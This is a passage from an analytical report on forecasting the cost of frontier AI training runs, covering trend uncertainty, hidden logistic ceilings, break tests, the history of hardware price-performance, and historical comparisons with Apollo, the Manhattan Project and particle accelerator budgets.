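With eight yearly changes (m = 8) and a forecast four years ahead (h = 4), h + h²/m is 6. The standard deviation is 0.25 × √6, or 0.61 OOM, which is a factor of 4. The slope interval alone would give an uncertainty of a factor of about 2 over the same four years. This comparison understates the difference, because the factor of 2 covers 90% of cases, while one standard deviation covers about two thirds. The table shows both at the same coverage.

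| Years ahead | One standard deviation, random walk | One standard deviation, slope interval only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.8 | factor of 1.1 |
| 2 | factor of 2.5 | factor of 1.3 |
| 4 | factor of 4.1 | factor of 1.6 |
| 8 | factor of 10 | factor of 2.5 |

Starting from Grok 4's estimated cost of $500 million in July 2025, growth of 2.4 times a year leads to about $17 billion in July 2029. Uncertainty in the slope alone gives a 90% range of $8 billion to $35 billion. The random walk gives a 90% range of about $1.6 billion to $170 billion. If shocks carry over from year to year, as they did in the hindcasts, the range is wider still, and one standard deviation would be a factor of 6. Uncertainty about Grok 4's cost would widen the range further.

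Such a wide range is of little use for planning, but eight years of noisy data don't support a narrower one. It also gives equal probability to upward and downward surprises, whereas a limit on spending would make downward ones more likely.

### How a ceiling stays hidden

Farmer and Lafond also extrapolated the growth of solar energy, which had risen 42.5% a year while total energy use rose 2.6%. At those rates solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Another five years at the same rates would bring it to 100%, so solar's growth has to slow at some point.

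The simplest curve that bends in this way is the logistic curve, which starts as an exponential and levels off at a ceiling L:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Early on, a logistic curve y with ceiling L is almost the same as the exponential L·e^(k(t − t₀)). The ratio of the curve to the exponential is 1 − y/L, so the curve lies −log₁₀(1 − y/L) orders of magnitude below it. The growth rate of y is also proportional to 1 − y/L, so it falls as y approaches the ceiling.

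| Share of ceiling reached | Distance below the exponential (OOM) | Growth per year, if it began at 3.5 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 3.1 times |
| 25% | 0.12 | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.9 times |
| 75% | 0.60 | 1.4 times |
| 90% | 1.00 | 1.1 times |

At half the ceiling, cost is only a factor of 2 (0.3 OOM) below the exponential, while the cost estimate for a single model trained on graphics chips can be wrong by a factor of 3 or 4. Averaging over many models gives limited help because their costs vary so much. The 41 models of Cottier and colleagues scatter around the fitted line by roughly 0.75 OOM, judging from the slope and quality of the fit. Detecting an average shortfall of 0.3 OOM with reasonable confidence would take about 25 new models, or five years' worth at the rate such models appeared in the sample.

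At an initial growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the curve takes less than two years to rise from 10% of the ceiling to half of it, and the same time again to reach 90%. By the time the data showed the bend, most of the slowdown would already be over.

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* why better statistics cannot solve this problem. Early data tell us a lot about the growth rate but very little about whatever will later slow it down. In one of their examples, growth continues at full speed until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Two such curves with different ceilings are identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches its halfway point, so even infinitely many perfect measurements before then could not distinguish them. Spending could plausibly behave like this, since investors may fund every request in full until they approach the most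 they are willing to lose.

A logistic fit still gives an estimate of the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues found that early estimates tend to be about twice the current level, with the turning point close to the present. When GPT-4 came out, a fit with that bias would have put the ceiling on training cost at around $80 million, and Grok 4 later cost about six times that. Peak oil forecasts have a similar history. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak while production rose.

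The uncertainty is large even when the true curve is known to be logistic. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) reports an extremely wide confidence region when the ceiling is estimated from early and middle data alone. Information from outside the series helps more than a better fit does. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a curve with a ceiling of 1 and took five noisy measurements from before the turning point. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to infer the growth rate, and 1.04 when they already knew it. For AI spending, the most useful outside information is about what sets the ceiling, such as how much money investors can supply.

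The same problem affects forecasts of AI capabilities. The research organisation METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) compared several curves on METR's data. It found that an S-shaped curve fitted far better than an exponential within the same forecasting model, and it forecast a plateau in the near future. However, the forecasting model is built on the assumption that progress levels off without another breakthrough, so the plateau is partly an assumption. METR's measurements have since risen from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, in its January 2026 table, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in May. A plateau could still lie above that level, and METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

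A good fit to past spending is evidence that growth was roughly constant, and it gives a reasonable estimate of the rate. It is also weak evidence against a ceiling at or just above the current level, since growth near such a ceiling would already have slowed noticeably. But it cannot distinguish a ceiling ten times the current level from no ceiling.

### Testing for a break in the trend

The standard way to check whether a slope has changed at a given date is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. It compares one line through all n data points with separate lines before and after the date. If S is the sum of squared deviations from the single line, and S₁ and S₂ are the sums for the separate lines, then

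F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / 2] / [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 4)]

A large F means that splitting the data improves the fit by more than chance would explain. In a large sample, the usual threshold is about 3.

That threshold applies only if the analyst chose the date in advance. Anyone who looks at the chart first and tests the most suspicious date will find breaks too often. The Quandt–Andrews test corrects for this by calculating F for every date except those near the ends of the series and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold, about 5.9 in large samples. Because it excludes the ends, the test cannot detect a break in the last year or two, which is usually the one forecasters care about.

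Both tests are unreliable if the data follow a random walk, because an ordinary run of shocks in one direction can look like a change in slope. It is safer to compare the average yearly change before and after the date, which is equivalent to checking whether the latest value falls outside the range the random-walk formula predicts.

With yearly noise of 0.25 OOM and only eight earlier changes to estimate the trend from, a partial slowdown can take years to detect. If cost had been growing 3.5 times a year and then stopped growing, it would be two standard deviations below the forecast after one year. If the growth rate instead halved on a log scale, to 1.9 times a year, reaching that gap would take about six years.

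Analysts expect hyperscaler capital expenditure to level off after 2027, with a consensus of $1.1–1.2 trillion for 2030. If spending instead kept growing at its 2022–2026 average rate, it would reach about $3.8 trillion that year. The consensus is only 1.4 standard deviations below this extrapolation, because the trend is estimated from just four yearly changes, with noise of 0.13 orders of magnitude (OOM). Even if spending stayed flat for three years, these data could not rule out that the old growth rate still held.

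## The record of hardware cost per operation

The cost of a computation has fallen for about eighty years, longer than almost any other exponential trend in technology. Forecasters have relied on this decline for decades, and in the identity for training cost it is the term that lowers the total. The rate of decline has ranged from almost zero to 0.32 orders of magnitude (OOM) per year.

### From hand calculation to the personal computer

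Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006 using data on 253 devices. He assigned a speed of 1 to hand calculation, based on a person adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying two in 80 seconds. He calculated each machine's hourly cost, mostly the cost of capital, and divided it by the machine's speed on this scale.

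No single test suits both an adding machine and a personal computer, so he linked several, starting with the time an addition takes and ending with modern suites of test programs. Errors could build up across these links, so he also timed a Dell computer on plain additions and multiplications. He found it 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion on the chained index.

The cost per operation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion over the whole period, nearly all of it after the Second World War. A Chow test placed the break in the trend at 1944, although that year was not clearly distinguishable from its neighbours in the data. Engineers were then replacing mechanical calculators with relays, vacuum tubes and stored programs.

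Nordhaus also fitted a line whose slope could change every ten years from 1945. The table gives his rates and those of later studies, converted to OOM per year.

| Period | Hardware | OOM per year | Doubling time of price-performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | calculators | about 0 | – | Nordhaus |
| 1945–1955 | computers | 0.20 | 1.5 years | Nordhaus |
| 1955–1965 | computers | 0.18 | 1.6 years | Nordhaus |
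| 1965–1975 | computers | 0.16 | 1.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1975–1985 | computers | 0.09 | 3.2 years | Nordhaus |
| 1985–1995 | computers | 0.32 | 0.9 years | Nordhaus |
| 1995–2006 | computers | 0.26 | 1.1 years | Nordhaus |
| 2005–2015 | general-purpose processors | 0.09 | 3.4 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2015–2022 | general-purpose processors | 0.01 | 21 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2006–2015 | graphics chips | 0.14 | 2.1 years | Coyle and Hampton |
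| 2015–2022 | graphics chips | 0.08 | 3.7 years | Coyle and Hampton |
| 2023–2025 | AI chips, weighted by spending | 0.17 | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The accelerations in 1945 and 1985 are statistically clear, while the slowdowns around 1975 and 1995 are less certain. Nordhaus could not explain why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

(The original papers need care, because all of them give rates in percent but mean different things by it. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms, so his 45% a year is a factor of 1.57. Coyle and Hampton use base 10, so their 8% for graphics chips is a factor of 1.21. Epoch AI's 49% is simply a factor of 1.49.)

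### Slower progress after 2005

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022 and found that gains in price-performance fell by more than half after 2005, then almost stopped after 2015. Nordhaus had written in 2007 that the history of computing showed no slackening of innovation, but ordinary processors were already improving more slowly by then.

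The 2005 breakpoint has a physical basis. Until about 2004, a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held, so manufacturers could double the number of transistors without using more power. This pattern is called Dennard scaling. When it ended, heat limited how fast processors could run, and designers had to add more cores instead, which helps only with work that can be split up.

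The near-standstill after 2015 depends heavily on one of Coyle and Hampton's four benchmarks, in which the cost of a computation rose. They suggest that demand for this kind of performance, including from AI, may have pushed prices up. The other three benchmarks average 0.04 OOM per year, still less than half the previous decade's rate.

The research group AI Impacts had noticed a slowdown earlier. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run datasets and concluded that computing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous quarter century, or 0.25 OOM per year. The datasets overlap, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that a tenfold gain took 10 to 16 years, or 0.06 to 0.10 OOM per year, for hardware released between about 2011 and 2017. The group warned that it had corrected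 errors mainly when results looked unbelievable, so the remaining errors were probably biased towards believable results.

By then, AI developers had moved to graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple operations at once. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, fitted a line to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% interval 2.24 to 2.72), a growth rate of 0.12 OOM per year. Cottier assumed this trend when he estimated training costs in 2023.

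The price-performance of the 26 GPUs in Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's data that researchers had used for machine learning doubled faster, every 2.07 years. The difference was not statistically significant, and laboratories may have bought better chips over time, so Hobbhahn and Besiroglu did not take it as evidence of faster engineering. For the chips with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling was slower, every 2.95 years.

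Coyle and Hampton fitted the same GPU dataset with a break in 2015 and found that growth in price-performance slowed from 0.14 to 0.08 orders of magnitude per year, a change that a single trend line does not show. At the later rate, price-performance improves tenfold every 12 years, which is within AI Impacts' range.

### One generation of chips since 2023

Epoch AI's current figure, growth of 49% a year since 2023, gives more weight to chips that sell more, whereas the earlier studies weighted every chip model equally regardless of sales. Epoch AI divides the total computing power of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total spent on them. The calculation covers 24 chip models over 12 quarters.

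This average rises mainly when buyers switch to a new generation. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, gave only 25% more performance per dollar at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2023, and that gain came from a lower price and general inflation. The larger gains came from replacing it with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up a fifth of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and about four fifths a year later. Chips bought in 2024 gave 23% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2023, and chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more than those bought in 2024.

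Once nearly everyone has switched to a new hardware generation, the gains nearly stop. Epoch AI's quarterly data imply that the average rose by about 16% between the second and third quarters of 2025, but only by 2–3% between the third and fourth. The measured rate therefore depends on how many generation changes the period includes, and this period includes one large change. Comparing the first quarter with the last gives about 40% a year instead of 49%. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling the twelve quarters, so it captures little of the uncertainty about when the next generation will arrive or how good it will be.

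The recent rate is nevertheless faster than the GPU trend up to 2021. It is close to the rate in the early computer age and well below the rates Nordhaus found for 1985 to 2006.

### Number formats, margins and memory

A chip can perform more operations per second if each number takes up fewer bits. In AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), the time for a tenfold fall in price was 17 years for operations on 32-bit numbers, 10 years for 16-bit numbers, and 5 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition in one step. Growth in price-performance therefore ranges from 0.06 to 0.20 orders of magnitude per year, depending on the operation. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu doubted the fastest figure because it rested on nine data points. In their own data, 16-bit and 32-bit price-performance grew at about the same rate.

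Some popular claims about GPU progress don't separate out the gains from smaller number formats. Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, holds that GPU performance grows 25-fold every five years, or 0.28 OOM per year. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) argues that this figure compares 16-bit performance in older chips with 4-bit performance in newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate. Gains from shrinking formats cannot continue for long, because 4-bit formats leave few bits to remove.

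Epoch AI avoids the problem by multiplying a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers then gets the same score for both. But training compute is usually a count of operations, regardless of how many bits each one uses. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits might get twice as many operations for the same money, and the 49% figure would not include that gain.

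Profit margins also affect measured price-performance, because Epoch AI's prices include Nvidia's profit but not Google's or Amazon's. Moving a tenth of the spending in late 2025 from Nvidia's GB300 to Google's TPU v6e would have raised average price-performance by about 15% without any improvement in either chip. A price cut by Nvidia would also raise the average without any technical progress.

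In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and supplies it with data, made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The logic die, which does the calculating, made up about 13%. Total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. The 63% estimate has a range of 60–67% if only the cost of memory varies, and 54–73% if memory and the other components are at opposite extremes of their cost ranges.

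Those figures are production costs, not prices, and cover the chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design. Buyers spent about $196 billion on AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's quarterly data, so components were roughly a quarter of the purchase price and memory perhaps a sixth. If memory doubled in price and sellers passed on only the extra cost, chip prices would rise about 17%. That would cancel around five months of progress at 49% a year.

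More memory per chip raises the price without adding operations per second, so it lowers measured price-performance even when it makes the chip more useful. Using peak speed overstates price-performance, because a processor that has to wait for data performs fewer operations per second than its specified peak. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, computing speed doubled about every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every four.

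Chips account for less than half the cost of a training run. If servers, networks and electricity improve more slowly than chips, the cost of a whole run falls more slowly than chip prices do.

### Why a falling price is a poor precedent for rising budgets

Computation has become cheaper over eighty years because manufacturing and chip design improved. This is not evidence that anyone can keep raising compute budgets for that long.

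A price can also fall by a much larger factor than a budget can grow. Nordhaus's rates imply that the cost of a computation fell by more than 12 orders of magnitude between 1945 and 2006. A $1 million budget that grew by the same factor would be more than ten thousand times the world's annual output.

Nordhaus also gives some evidence of how spending changed as the price of computation collapsed. Computers, software and office equipment rose from 0.1% of the US capital stock in 1945 to 2.3% in 2000, so their share grew by about 6%, or 0.025 OOM, a year. This share covers the whole economy, and the budgets of the largest projects could have grown at a different rate, but cheaper computation did not by itself make spending grow very rapidly.

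The trend has sometimes failed badly even as a forecast of prices. Extrapolating the 1975–1985 rate for another ten years gives about 9-fold growth in price-performance by 1995, but the actual growth was about 1,700-fold, almost 200 times as much. Extrapolating Coyle and Hampton's 2000–2005 rate for ordinary processors, 0.19 OOM per year, gives growth of about 2,000-fold by 2022, but the actual growth was about 10-fold. Buyers who switched to GPUs did considerably better, but a forecaster in 2005 would have had to foresee the switch.

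One response is that the rate changes because each type of hardware follows its own S-curve, and a new type then takes over. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* fits the series since 1900 with a curve whose doubling time keeps shrinking and has already fallen to 0.93 years. In this view, the slower GPU trends describe only one type of hardware near the end of its curve. The replacement of ordinary processors by GPUs fits that account, but the measured rates do not, because price-performance doubled about every 0.9 years in 1985–1995 and no later estimate in the table is as fast. Much of the upward bend in a curve fitted to the whole century also comes from the break in the 1940s.

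### Compute growth on a flat budget

Carey (2018) noted that once spending on the largest AI experiments stopped growing, the experiments would still grow slowly as hardware improved. With a constant budget, training compute grows at the same rate as price-performance.

On a flat budget, improvement of 49% a year would multiply the compute for a run by 1.49^10, or about 54, over ten years. The recent trend of 5 times a year would multiply it by 5^10, or about 9.8 million. Starting from Grok 4's roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations in July 2025, the largest run in 2035 would use about 3 × 10²⁸ operations on a flat budget and 5 × 10³³ on the trend. The trend would pass the flat-budget figure for 2035 after two and a half years, around the start of 2028.

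Spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of about 180,000. Starting from Grok 4's estimated $500 million, a single run would then cost about $90 trillion, roughly three times the annual output of the United States.

The flat-budget figure depends on which part of the hardware record continues.

| Rate that continues for ten years | OOM per year | Growth in compute |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processors, 2015–2022 | 0.01 | 1.4-fold |
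| GPUs, 2015–2022 | 0.08 | 6.5-fold |
| GPUs, 2006–2021 | 0.12 | 17-fold |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 0.17 | 54-fold (22 to 159) |
| Computers, 1985–1995 | 0.32 | 1,700-fold |
| Training compute since 2020, with rising budgets | 0.70 | 9.8 million-fold |

On a flat budget, even a repeat of the fastest decade on record for improvements in hardware cost per operation would leave compute more than 5,000 times below the trend. Uncertainty about future chips makes it hard to predict how fast compute would grow on that budget, but leaves little doubt that growth would fall short of the recent pace.

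"Flat" here means flat after inflation, because Epoch AI measures price-performance in constant dollars. If the budget stayed the same in nominal dollars, compute would grow about 41-fold over the decade. Compute would stop growing only if budgets fell by a third each year.

Developers could also do somewhat better than the table for a while. If the industry's yearly chip purchases levelled off, the number of chips in use would keep rising until retirements caught up. If chips last five years and the computing power sold had been growing 2.5 times a year, this would be a one-time gain of about 60% in the total. Developers could give a larger share of their chips to a single run, or let it take longer, but both mean spending more on that run.

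Price-performance might not keep growing at 49% if spending stalled. Chip designers pay for new generations out of their sales, so flat sales could delay the next one. But weak demand would put pressure on Nvidia's margins and memory prices, which could make chips cheaper for a few years even if engineering slowed.

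## The budgets of large scientific projects

The US government has twice raised spending on a single technical project about as fast as AI developers have raised spending on their largest training runs. It did so for the Manhattan Project (1942–1946), which built the first atomic bombs, and for NASA's Apollo program (1960–1973), which landed astronauts on the Moon. Neither project's spending grew that fast for more than about four years. Particle accelerators grew for much longer, but their prices rose far more slowly than the cost of AI training.

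### Apollo, year by year

Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* reconstructs the program's yearly costs, mostly from NASA's budget submissions to Congress. Its total of $25.8 billion is within 2% of what NASA reported in 1973. This total includes launch facilities, test sites and salaries, which the often-quoted figure of about $20 billion leaves out. The table adds growth rates and approximate shares of US GDP.

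| Fiscal year | Apollo spending ($ billion) | Factor on previous year | OOM | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.06 | – | – | 0.01% |
| 1961 | 0.30 | 5.2 | 0.72 | 0.05% |
| 1962 | 0.88 | 2.9 | 0.47 | 0.15% |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 0.36 | 0.31% |
| 1964 | 3.17 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.46% |
| 1965 | 3.20 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.43% |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.41% |
| 1967 | 3.38 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.39% |
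| 1968 | 3.01 | 0.89 | −0.05 | 0.32% |
| 1969 | 2.45 | 0.82 | −0.09 | 0.24% |
| 1970 | 1.93 | 0.79 | −0.10 | 0.18% |
| 1971 | 1.11 | 0.58 | −0.24 | 0.10% |
| 1972 | 0.78 | 0.70 | −0.16 | 0.06% |
| 1973 | 0.18 | 0.23 | −0.63 | 0.01% |

Spending rose 55-fold from 1960 to 1964, an average of 0.44 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of 2.7, per year. But growth slowed every year and had almost stopped by 1965. A forecaster who extended the 1960–1964 average to 1967 would have predicted $64 billion, 19 times the actual figure and more than 7% of US GDP.

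Spending on the Apollo program began to fall before the first landing in July 1969, because developing the rockets and spacecraft cost more than flying them. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA stated in its budget proposal in 1973 that the program had met its objectives and needed no further money.

NASA's total budget grew more slowly than Apollo's. NASA's rose from $0.52 billion in 1960 to $3.67 billion in 1963, according to a NASA table reprinted in Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*. It reached $5.2 billion in 1965, or 5.3% of the federal budget, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. From 1960 to 1965, it grew by an average of 0.20 OOM per year.

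The same NASA table lists $0.1 million for Apollo itself in 1960 and $617 million in 1963, which is growth of 1.26 OOM per year. Dreier's figures for the same years give 0.51. Dreier advises against using the table, which leaves out the early development of the Saturn rockets and includes 1962 test money that NASA apparently never spent.

Published figures for Apollo-era space spending at its peak range from 0.4% to 0.8% of GDP, mainly because they cover different spending. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) gives 0.4% for Apollo alone in 1966. The 0.8% figure is for all of NASA. Carey calculated about 0.5% for NASA from a total of $4.5 billion, which covers only the agency's research and development account.

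### The Manhattan Project and the figure of 1%

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million for 1942–1944. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending at $1.89 billion by the end of 1945.

Summaries of the Manhattan Project usually give only totals, but these are enough for a rough growth rate. Spending had reached $100 million a month by mid-1944, or $1.2 billion a year, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. If spending over the following 18 months averaged between half and three quarters of that level, the project had spent $0.5–1.0 billion by mid-1944. When spending grows exponentially, the total so far equals the current yearly rate divided by the growth rate in natural logarithms, so these figures imply growth of 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude per year for about two years.

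The Congressional Research Service says Manhattan Project spending peaked in 1946, while Brookings says it peaked in 1944. The Service's own percentages support an earlier date than 1946. It puts peak spending at 1.0% of federal outlays and 0.4% of GDP, so outlays must have been about 40% of GDP that year. This fits 1944 and 1945, but by 1946 outlays had fallen to about 25% of GDP. The spending totals also leave only about $0.3 billion for 1946, roughly a third of the $0.9 billion that 0.4% of wartime GDP represents.

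Writers on AI often say that the Manhattan Project cost 1% of GDP. Carey, for example, wrote that the United States spent 1% of annual GDP on it, and used that share to estimate how much a government might spend on one AI experiment. His source was a 2017 report by Greg Allen and Taniel Chan, which compared the project's three-year cost of $2 billion with the GDP of 1945. That cost was nearly 1% of one year's GDP, but it averaged about 0.3% a year over the three years. Even a full year of spending at the mid-1944 monthly rate would have come to only about 0.5%.

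The difference matters little when estimating how much a country might spend on a project in total. But a forecaster who treats 1% as a yearly budget allows for more than twice what the government spent in its peak year.

Carey also wrote that all spending on nuclear weapons came to 4.5% of GDP for several years afterwards. He calculated this by multiplying nuclear weapons' average share of defense spending in 1947–1952 (30%) by defense's share of GDP in 1952 (15%). But defense was only about 5% of GDP in the years before the Korean War, so spending on nuclear weapons was then closer to 1.5% of GDP. Still, unlike Apollo's budget, spending on nuclear weapons recovered after the wartime project ended and rose well above its earlier peak.

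### Faster than AI, but for a shorter time

| Spending | OOM per year during the rise | Length of the rise | Peak share of US GDP | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.5–1.0 (rough) | about 2 years | 0.4% | down by about two thirds by 1946 |
| Apollo | 0.44 | 4 years | 0.4–0.5% | down 77% from 1967 to 1972 |
| NASA as a whole | 0.20 | 5 years | 0.7–0.8% | steep fall from the mid-1960s |
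| Largest AI training runs | 0.38 (since 2016) or 0.54 (since 2020) | at least 8 years | about 0.002% so far | – |

Training cost has grown about as fast as Apollo's budget did during its rise, but for at least twice as long. This was possible largely because training cost started from a much lower level. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million, or about 0.002% of US GDP. That is a smaller share than Apollo's in 1960, before Congress decided to fund the Moon landing.

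A developer's total compute spending is closer to Apollo's in scale. Anthropic is spending on compute at an annual rate of $40 billion, about 0.13% of US GDP, which is nearly Apollo's share in 1962. Apollo's spending then grew by a factor of 2.3 in one year and 1.6 in the next before levelling off. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and one more year at that rate would take it past Apollo's peak share of GDP.

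Inflation-adjusted dollars understate how large older projects were relative to the economy of their time. TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026) compares nearly $1.6 trillion of AI investment since 2013 with $36 billion for the Manhattan Project and $250–300 billion for Apollo, which makes AI about five times as expensive as the two together. But the US economy was far smaller then. Dreier calculated that the same share of GDP as Apollo would have been $641 billion in 2019, more than twice Apollo's inflation-adjusted cost. Scaled to the economy of 2026, the two projects together come to about $1.2 trillion, so the AI total, which covers 13 years and investors around the world, is only about a third larger.

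### Particle accelerators and the Livingston plot

Apollo and the Manhattan Project each ended after building one thing, but particle physicists, like AI developers, kept building larger versions of the same kind of machine because each added new capabilities. An accelerator speeds up particles such as protons and smashes them into a target or into each other, and higher-energy collisions can produce heavier particles.

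In the 1950s, the physicist M. Stanley Livingston plotted the energy of accelerators on a logarithmic scale against the year they began operating. The highest energies followed a nearly straight line, rising tenfold about every six years.

No single design followed that line for long. Sparking limited machines that accelerated particles with one high voltage. The cyclotron avoided this by sending particles around a magnet many times and giving them a small push on each turn, but near the speed of light the particles fell out of step with the pushes. Changing the timing of the pushes solved that problem, but a single magnet large enough for the next step became too expensive. The synchrotron replaced it with a ring of smaller magnets. In 1952 Livingston and two colleagues published a way to focus the beam more tightly, which allowed even smaller magnets and made much larger rings affordable.

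From the 1970s on, a different change kept the plot straight. When a beam hits a stationary target, most of its energy goes into pushing the debris forward. Two beams that meet head-on don't waste energy in this way. For two proton beams of energy E each, a single beam would need an energy of about

E(equivalent) = 2E² / mc²

to produce the same collision with a stationary proton, where mc² is the proton's rest energy of 0.94 gigaelectronvolts (GeV). Doubling the energy of both beams therefore quadruples the equivalent energy, and physicists began to plot this instead.

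| Machine | Year | Energy per beam (GeV) | Equivalent energy (GeV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ernest Lawrence's cyclotron, Berkeley | 1932 | 0.0012 | 0.0012 |
| Proton Synchrotron, CERN | 1959 | 24 | 24 |
| Main Ring, Fermilab | 1976 | 500 | 500 |
| Tevatron, Fermilab | 1987 | 900 | 1.7 million |
| Large Hadron Collider, CERN | 2022 | 6,800 | 99 million |

The equivalent energy of particle accelerators grew by 0.17 OOM per year from 1932 to 1987, as fast as in Livingston's time, and then by only 0.05 OOM per year to 2022. Growth in energy per beam slowed sooner, from 0.13 OOM per year up to 1976 to less than 0.03 afterwards. Between 1976 and 1987, the trend therefore appeared to have broken in energy per beam but not in equivalent energy. The choice of measure matters in the same way for chips when the size of the number format changes.

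The prices of particle accelerators rose much more slowly than their energies. The Bevatron, a leading accelerator of 1954, cost about $10 million, and the last estimates for the largest machine planned in 1993 were around $11 billion. Prices therefore grew by 0.08 OOM per year, or a factor of 1.2, and general inflation accounted for about a fifth of that growth. AI developers, by contrast, get most of the growth in training compute from larger budgets.

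### The Superconducting Super Collider

The US Department of Energy began building the $11 billion Superconducting Super Collider in Texas. Its ring was to be 87 kilometers around, with 20,000 GeV per beam, or 850 million GeV in equivalent energy. If it had opened around 1999 as planned, it would have been several years ahead of the 1932–1987 trend.

The cost estimate for the Superconducting Super Collider was $4.4 billion when President Reagan approved the project in 1987. It rose to $5.9 billion in 1989, $8.25 billion in 1991 and about $11 billion in 1993. In June 1993 the House of Representatives kept the space station by a single vote and voted against the Super Collider the next day. Congress ended the project that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometers of tunnel.

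The United States could easily have afforded the Super Collider. Its estimated cost of $11 billion, spread over ten years, was less than 0.02% of GDP a year, while Apollo had taken more than 0.4% at its peak. The project lost support because its estimate kept rising while Congress was trying to cut the deficit, because foreign partners contributed little, and because the rivalry with the Soviet Union had ended. The most the government could have paid was therefore a poor guide to when this spending trend would stop.

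Not every project's estimate rose. The B-Factory, a smaller accelerator project, still had its initial estimate of $293 million in 1994, according to AIP's *CRS Analysis of Federal Big Science Projects* (1994), though it was then four years from its expected completion. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, saved money by putting the Large Hadron Collider in a tunnel it had already dug for an earlier machine, and paid for the collider largely out of a roughly constant yearly budget. The collider first ran at high energy in 2010, with beams far below the Super Collider's planned energy.

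### Derek de Solla Price on the growth of science

The historian of science Derek de Solla Price argued in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science could not keep growing exponentially. By his count, journals, papers and scientists had doubled every 10 to 15 years for about three centuries, a rate of 0.02–0.03 OOM per year. That is slow by the standards of AI, but faster than population or economic growth. He calculated that if it continued, there would eventually be more scientists than people. He concluded that growth had to follow a logistic curve, and he thought the turning point was near.

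According to Price, growth that approaches a limit may flatten smoothly, swing up and down, or collapse, or a new logistic curve may start from the top of the old one. He called the last of these escalation and gave Livingston's accelerators as an example. Livingston's plot looked like one exponential because successive designs each added a new logistic curve.

Price's prediction fits research spending better than research output. US research and development was about 2.8% of GDP in 1964, fell to near 2% in the late 1970s and did not pass 3% until about 2020. The number of scientific papers kept growing by several percent a year. Price was right that science's share of the economy could not keep growing at the old rate, but he could not have used his argument to predict where that share would settle. He also expected the size of the whole economy to set the limit, but the Super Collider failed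 even though its cost was a tiny fraction of national output.

### How far these cases apply to AI

Public projects end when they reach their goal. The government had its bomb in 1945 and its Moon landing in 1969, and the budgets fell whether or not the country could have kept paying. AI developers have no comparable endpoint, so the fall in Apollo's budget is weak evidence that AI spending will fall in the same way. But a fixed goal also protects a budget while it is growing. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the Manhattan Project what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a blank check, without knowing what it was for, whereas investors in an AI company can ask for results at any time.

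Apollo could grow only as long as Congress voted for more money, whereas an AI developer whose sales grow can pay for the next cluster partly out of income and partly by borrowing against it. This is the best reason to expect AI spending to grow for longer than Apollo's did, but relying on revenue also makes spending depend on customers. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* describes researchers' argument that those projects could succeed without many people and firms adopting their technology, because the government was the only customer.

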